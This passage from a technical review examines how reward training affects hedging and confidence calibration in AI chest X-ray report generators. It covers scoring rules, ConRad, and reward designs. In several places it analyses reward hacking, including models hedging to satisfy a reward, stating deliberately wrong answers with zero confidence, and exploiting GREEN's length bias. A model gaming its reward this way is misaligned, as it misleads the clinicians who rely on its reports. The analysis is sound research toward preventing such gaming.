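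Suppose the SFT model hedged 60 effusions, of which 27 (45%) were present. Reward training adds hedges to 30 effusions that the model used to assert. If 27 of those are present, the rate among all hedged effusions rises to 54 of 90, or 60%. This is drift, because the model now hedges clear effusions. If 15 of the 30 are present, the rate is 42 of 90, or 47%. The newly hedged findings are then about as doubtful as the earlier ones, so the model's wording has improved. Distinguishing rates of 45% and 60% takes about 170 hedged effusions from each model.

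Comparing the hedges with a computer model's own uncertainty isn't a good substitute for checking whether the finding is there. Manzo and Ive tried a version of this comparison with a classifier that read MIMIC-CXR reports and decided whether edema was present. They estimated its uncertainty from how much its predictions varied across several versions of the network and how close the average prediction was to 50%. These estimates correlated only modestly with whether the rule-based programs had labeled the report uncertain. The training may partly explain this, because they converted uncertain labels to positive, to negative or at random to either, and the first two methods teach a classifier to give a definite answer for a hedged report.

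### From phrases to probabilities

The present-or-absent rates show whether "likely" and "possible" differ, but not whether either phrase gives readers the right impression. Checking that requires a probability for each phrase, which two published methods provide.

Rabaey and colleagues built their ranking of 42 phrases for Lunguage++ (2025), a set of MIMIC-CXR reports in which each finding has a probability. They used TrueSkill, a system for rating players of competitive games. Each phrase is a player, and a match consists of two report sentences with the name of the finding hidden. A language model picks the sentence that makes the finding sound more certain, and the winner's rating rises. Every pair of phrases played ten matches for each of four language models, or 34,440 matches in all. A curve then converts a rating *μ* into a probability:

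*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.089(*μ* − 24.89))).

The two constants make the curve pass through the radiologists' estimates for "most likely" and "less likely". A rating of 35, for example, becomes 0.71.

To score a new sentence, the method compares it with phrases that have similar ratings until its rank settles. It can therefore account for context, such as the difference between "probably pneumonia" and "probably pneumonia given patient history". Scoring cost about 4.5 cents per finding, so 2,000 hedged findings would cost about $90.

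These probabilities can reveal a change that the hedge rate misses. If a model replaces "likely effusion" with "effusion cannot be excluded", it hedges just as often, but the average probability of its hedged findings falls. The method measures only how likely the wording makes a finding sound, so it can't show whether the finding is present.

Wang and colleagues compare the wording of reports with outcomes. They give each phrase a range of probabilities instead of a single value, because readers interpret the same phrase differently. They take the ranges from a survey of 142 radiologists and represent each as a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1. To calculate how often findings are present at a stated probability of 0.6, for example, they average the outcomes of all the reports, giving more weight to phrases whose curves are higher at 0.6.

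Suppose that at the 60% point, "may" has a weight of 3 and "likely" a weight of 2, and each phrase occurs 100 times. If 50 of the "may" findings and 70 of the "likely" findings are present, the weighted rate is (3 × 50 + 2 × 70) / (3 × 100 + 2 × 100), or 58%. That is close to 60%, so the wording is well calibrated there.

The team applied this method to 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, each pair from scans of the same patient taken within 12 hours of each other. They took the wording from the X-ray report and used the CT report to determine whether the finding was present. Radiologists were generally underconfident with phrases such as "possibly", meaning that the finding was present more often than the phrase implied, and overconfident with phrases such as "likely". They also tended to be underconfident about atelectasis and overconfident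 about infection, though individual radiologists differed.

A generator that imitates radiologists will probably inherit these errors, so poor calibration after reward training is evidence of drift only if the SFT model was better calibrated. The two models should also be compared separately for each finding, because a shift from mentioning infection to mentioning atelectasis could otherwise look like a change in confidence.

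### Why the reference report is not enough

The radiologist who wrote the reference usually saw the same X-ray, so the reference can miss the same findings as the generator. It is least useful for doubtful findings, because the radiologist often hedged them too, and "possible pneumonia" doesn't establish whether the patient had pneumonia. The reward also used the reference text, so a model that had learned to exploit the reward could look well calibrated when judged against similar references.

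Wang and colleagues treat CT as the outcome because it shows the chest in three dimensions and in greater detail than an X-ray. But patients who have a CT within 12 hours of an X-ray are probably sicker or harder to diagnose than most, and CT reports also contain hedges. Wang and colleagues replaced a hedged CT finding with the probability that its phrase means "more likely present than absent", which keeps the case in the analysis but leaves unknown whether the finding was present. Their extraction program was also less accurate on CT reports (91%) than on X-ray reports (97%).

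CT can confirm that a finding is present, but expert readers are needed to judge how clearly it shows on the X-ray. Several radiologists would grade the finding in each image as clear, doubtful or not visible, without seeing either generated report. Their grades matter because the definition of drift depends on the evidence in the image. A small effusion may be obvious on CT but invisible on the X-ray, so a generator that hedged it would not have been too cautious. A new hedge would be strong evidence of drift if every reader graded the effusion as clear and CT confirmed it.

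Wang and colleagues' dataset contains only reports, so a laboratory would need to collect its own pairs with X-ray images. If its generator hedged effusions as often as the radiologists in Rabaey and colleagues' sample did, 2,662 pairs would contain about 340 hedged effusions, twice the 170 needed above. They would contain only about 20 hedged pneumothoraces, too few to show whether those hedges carry any information.

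## Rewards under which a hedge pays only when it is accurate

A reward that favors honest doubt has to penalize both hedging a finding that is obvious on the image and asserting one that is doubtful. McCoubrie similarly advises radiologists to express real uncertainty but avoid hedging when they are highly certain. The penalty on vague diagnoses described earlier wouldn't discourage both mistakes. Partial credit can, but only if the developer chooses the reward values well, while proper scoring rules do so without that tuning.

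### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule compares a stated probability with what turned out to be true. The rule is proper if stating the probability one believes gives the best average score. The best-known proper rule is the Brier score, for which lower is better. It equals (*q* − *y*)², where *q* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent.

Suppose a model's probability for an effusion is 0.3.

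| Stated probability | Score if present | Score if absent | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |

If the model's probability is *p* and it states *q*, the average score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². Only the second term depends on *q*, and it is zero when *q* equals *p*. The formula also penalizes unwarranted hedging. For an obvious effusion with a probability of 0.95, stating 0.5 worsens the average score from about 0.05 to 0.25.

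To apply the rule to prose, a developer can assign each phrase a probability using one of the mappings from the previous section. The phrase whose value is closest to the model's probability is then the best choice. If a denial counts as 0, a typical hedge as 0.46, "most likely" as 0.84 and a firm assertion as 1, then "most likely" scores best when the model's probability is between 0.65 and 0.92, and the firm assertion scores best above 0.92.

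If the reward scores only the findings a report mentions, a generator can still avoid the penalty on doubtful findings by leaving them out. To prevent this, the reward can score a fixed list of findings in every report and treat unmentioned ones as having a stated probability of 0. In the example, leaving out the effusion would then carry an average penalty of 0.30, compared with 0.21 for an accurate hedge.

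### When a calibration reward favors wrong claims

A different problem arises when the model chooses a claim and also states its confidence in it, because the Brier penalty can then favor a false claim over a probable one. Suppose the best available claim has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states it with a confidence of 0.6, the average Brier penalty is 0.24. The model would receive no penalty for making a claim that is certainly false and stating zero confidence in it.

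Damani and colleagues solve this by adding a point for correctness, so the reward is 1 − (*q* − 1)² for a correct answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. When confidence is accurate, the average reward is *p*², so the claim more likely to be right always gets a higher reward on average. On the question-answering task, the calibration error was 0.03 with this reward and 0.37 with a reward for correctness alone, while accuracy was 62.1% and 63.0%, respectively. On other tasks, this reward gave a calibration error of 0.21 instead of 0.46.

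*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* shows that combining a correctness reward with a Brier penalty is safe only if the penalty's weight is at most 1. At a weight of 2, a claim with a 25% chance of being right averages −0.125, while a deliberate error with zero confidence scores 0. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, has no upper limit on its penalty, and adding a fixed bonus for correctness doesn't make it safe. In the paper's experiments, models could learn to exploit unsafe rewards on some questions in ordinary datasets.

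### ConRad

ConRad, which Bani-Harouni and colleagues published in March 2026, applies a proper scoring rule to radiology reports. It trains MedGemma to write the findings section from all the X-rays in a study and the reason for the examination, and then to state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. The team rescales this number to a 0 to 1 range.

The training method is GRPO. If *s* is the report's GREEN score and *c* the stated confidence, the reward is

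100 × [*s* log *c* + (1 − *s*) log(1 − *c*)].

For a report with a GREEN score of 0.3, the reward is −61 if the stated confidence is 0.3 and −164 if it is 0.9. A second version states a confidence after every sentence. Its reward replaces *s* with 1 if the reference report supports the sentence and 0 if it doesn't, then averages over the sentences.

This reward on its own would favor reports that are certain to be wrong. ConRad avoids this by computing the training loss only on the tokens that state the confidence, so GRPO does not directly reinforce any of the report's wording.

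The team trained the report-level version on 3,000 MIMIC-CXR samples and compared it with other ways of estimating confidence. In the table, correlation measures how closely confidence follows the GREEN score across reports.

| Method | Calibration error | Correlation | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, report only | – | – | 0.283 |
| Asking for a confidence, no training | 0.642 | 0.136 | 0.257 |
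| Supervised training on GREEN scores | 0.206 | 0.160 | 0.252 |
| Agreement among several sampled reports | 0.436 | 0.333 | 0.297 |
| Separate network reading MedGemma's internal states | 0.121 | 0.372 | 0.299 |
| ConRad | 0.106 | 0.431 | 0.252 |

Correlation matters because a model that output 0.25 for every report would also have a low calibration error, but it would not help the reader decide which reports to check. ConRad did best on both measures, but its lead over the separate network was small and the confidence intervals overlapped.

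The reports scored about 11% lower on GREEN than those MedGemma wrote when it wasn't asked to state its confidence. Most of that drop came from the request, which lowered the score from 0.283 to 0.257 before any training. The separate network avoids this drop because it doesn't change the prompt, though it needs access to the model's internal states.

Confidence in individual sentences was less reliable. Training on 1,500 samples reduced the calibration error from 0.438 to 0.239. The trained model ranked a supported sentence above an unsupported one about 63% of the time, up from 56%. It gave full confidence to only 53 of 6,317 sentences, and the references supported about 64% of those 53. Keeping only the full-confidence sentences would also remove most of the correct content, so the team recommends flagging doubtful sentences for review instead of deleting them.

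The report-level result also held on IU-Xray, which was not used to train ConRad. Calibration error there was 0.034, compared with 0.310 for the untrained model. Three raters also judged 50 reports sentence by sentence. The correlation between their average ratings and the model's confidence rose from 0.07 to 0.27, which is modest agreement in a small sample.

ConRad's confidence is only as good as GREEN, because a confidence of 0.3 predicts a GREEN score of 0.3, not a 30% chance that the patient has a particular disease. Gundersen and colleagues note that GREEN is prone to reward hacking through report length. ConRad's masked loss gives the model no direct incentive to exploit this, but using GREEN to train the report text as well would create one.

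The logarithmic score also slightly favors errors toward the middle of the scale. If the right value is 0.8, stating 0.95 lowers the expected score by 0.14 (before multiplying by 100), while stating 0.65 lowers it by 0.05. A model that can't estimate its accuracy precisely therefore does better to err toward 0.5. This matters because a proper rule guarantees accurate confidence only at the optimum, which training may not reach.

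### Does training confidence change the prose?

A stated confidence and a hedge can conflict. "Possible small effusion, confidence 9" could mean that the effusion is doubtful but the reference probably supports the sentence. A clinician might reasonably read it as a 90% chance of an effusion.

It is unknown whether training a model's stated confidence changes how much its reports hedge. ConRad's confidence and report text come from the same network, so training the confidence could also change the wording. The stable GREEN score suggests that report quality didn't change much, but GREEN doesn't count hedges, and the team doesn't report a count. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) notes that evaluations of language models have generally examined hedging, stated confidence and abstention separately. ConRad's code is public, so researchers could count hedges before and after its training.

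Training the prose and the confidence together could make hedging worse. Suppose a checker accepts "effusion" 60% of the time and "possible effusion" 80% of the time, because the hedged sentence is harder to contradict. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, the firm sentence would average 0.36 and the hedged one 0.64, so the reward would favor hedging and then stating high confidence in the hedge. The acceptance rates are invented, so this is conjecture, but it shows that a proper score for confidence does not by itself make hedges accurate.

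### Scoring what a reader would conclude

A more direct solution is to score the probability that a reader would infer from the report. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) proposes this for language models in general. A reader uses the generated text to forecast the answer to a question, and a proper scoring rule compares the forecast with the true answer. The average reward is highest when the text leads readers to accurate probabilities.

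For chest X-rays, the reader could be a program that estimates the probability of each finding from the report. Suppose an effusion has a probability of 0.9 and the report says that it "cannot be excluded". If the reader assigns that phrase 0.3, the average Brier score is 0.45. Wording that conveys 0.9 would improve the score to 0.09. Unlike ConRad, this reward would act on the hedge itself.

The generator could still exploit errors in the program that converts its wording into probabilities. If the program assigns "suggestive of" a probability of 0.9 but clinicians take it to mean 0.6, training would favor a phrase that misleads clinicians. Developers would need to compare the program's probabilities with clinicians' interpretations, and repeat the check after training because the generator might then use different phrases.

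A reward that uses the reference report as the outcome teaches the generator to predict what the radiologist wrote. Even clinicians' hedges predict this poorly. In *CheXthought*, 22.7% of clinicians' written readings were hedged but agreed with the original report, while 23.0% were confident but disagreed with it. Training with CT results as the outcome instead would require many more paired scans than a test would.

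Wang and colleagues offer an alternative that needs no reward training. They use their comparison with CT results to calculate which phrases radiologists should replace. For edema, this meant changing some uses of "present" and "likely" to "may", which reduced the Brier score on held-out reports. A generator's reports could be corrected in the same way, but because the correction uses only the phrases and not the images, it can't distinguish an obvious edema from a faint one if the generator called both "likely".

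### Control over what gets mentioned

Other recent work gives users control over how readily a generator mentions findings. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation*, trained a model with a control parameter λ between 0 and 1. Its clinical reward is

λ × precision + (1 − λ) × recall.

During training, the team picked a random λ for each sample and gave it to the model as an input. Users can therefore change λ without retraining, choosing a low value for screening, where missed findings matter most, or a high value when false alarms matter more. The clinical reward made up 90% of the total reward, and text overlap made up the other 10%.

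In tests on MIMIC-CXR, precision rose and recall fell as λ increased. F1 peaked at 0.571 when λ was 0.3, with a precision of 0.505 and a recall of 0.656. The version without the clinical reward or group-based training had an F1 of 0.342.

The parameter λ adjusts the threshold for mentioning a finding, but the threshold also depends on the rest of the report. Suppose a report has two correct findings and no errors, and the model can add a doubtful third. If the reference contains the third finding, mentioning it raises recall from 2/3 to 1. If the reference doesn't, mentioning it lowers precision from 1 to 2/3. Mentioning it therefore raises the expected reward when its probability exceeds λ. If the report also had one false alarm and one missed finding, the threshold at λ = 0.3 would be 0.20.

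None of this controls wording, because the reward counts uncertain labels as positive. At λ = 0, the clinical reward is recall alone, and a model can maximize it by mentioning every finding, hedged or not. One displayed case does show firmer wording, with the baseline model calling the heart's size "borderline" and the new model calling the heart enlarged, in agreement with the reference. But the team chose this single example, which comes from a different model, to illustrate an improvement.

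A separate step that decides which findings to mention can apply an explicit threshold. In *From Sampled Evidence to Radiology Reports*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) sample 32 reports for an image and count how many assert each finding. They include a finding in the final report if its count reaches a threshold chosen on separate data. In a more elaborate version, they estimate a probability for each finding and derive the threshold from the measure they want to maximize. For pooled F1, their formula gives a threshold of half the F1, which Lipton and colleagues proved optimal.

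Thresholds chosen for macro F1 raised macro F1 above that of a simple majority vote for all 13 generators on MIMIC-CXR, by 0.064 on average. On IU-Xray they raised macro F1 by 0.055 but lowered pooled F1 by 0.142, so a poorly chosen objective can still produce too many mentions. The gains sometimes shrank or reversed when another model turned the selected findings into text.

This method also discards hedges, since it counts an uncertain finding as not asserted. A developer could instead use the probability to choose the wording, with one threshold for mentioning a finding and a higher one for stating it firmly. The probabilities would have to be calibrated first, and Zhao and colleagues don't assume that their estimates are. They also caution that the share of sampled reports asserting a finding is not the probability that the finding is present.

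### Uncertain as its own class

The simplest change to a CheXbert reward is to score "uncertain" as its own class, which removes the advantage of hedging an effusion that the radiologist would have stated firmly. This needs no new data or probability estimates, and it preserves the distinction between uncertain and definite mentions, which binary labels can lose. *From Generative Modeling to Clinical Classification* (2026) keeps affirmed, negated and uncertain findings separate for this reason.

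The weakness is that the reward favors copying a radiologist's habits, whether or not the hedge was warranted. Callen, Dupont and colleagues (2020), in *Between Always and Never*, searched 642,569 report impressions by 171 radiologists at one institution for uncertainty terms. About 34% contained at least one, but the share for individual radiologists ranged from 20% to 55%. Years of experience didn't explain the variation, nor did subspecialty alone. Some of it probably reflects different patients, since the share was 40% for inpatients and 28% for outpatients.

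In *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis*, reviewers reassessed the reports' wording against fixed levels of certainty without looking at the scans again. The share of indeterminate reports fell from 15.5% to 12.0%, so more than a fifth of the apparent uncertainty came from the radiologists' wording. If chest X-ray reports are similar, a generator rewarded for matching the reference report would sometimes lose credit for using more accurate wording.

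Differences in vocabulary matter less when there is a single uncertain class. Wang and colleagues found that one radiologist often wrote "may" and another "likely", but both words fall into that class.

The labeler's mistakes also affect the reward directly. Irvin and colleagues reported an average F1 of 0.770 across findings for the rule-based program's detection of uncertainty, but it was only 0.470 in another evaluation. CheXbert is better, especially for pneumonia, where Smit and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.835 across positive, negative and uncertain labels, 0.151 higher than the rule-based program's. CheXbert's F1 for an enlarged cardiomediastinum was 0.713.

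Treating "uncertain" as its own class is therefore a reasonable safeguard for findings that radiologists usually state firmly, such as effusion. It works poorly for pneumonia, where a generator can still score highest by hedging every case. A generator could also earn credit without expressing doubt, by using the "unchanged" sentences that CheXbert labels uncertain.
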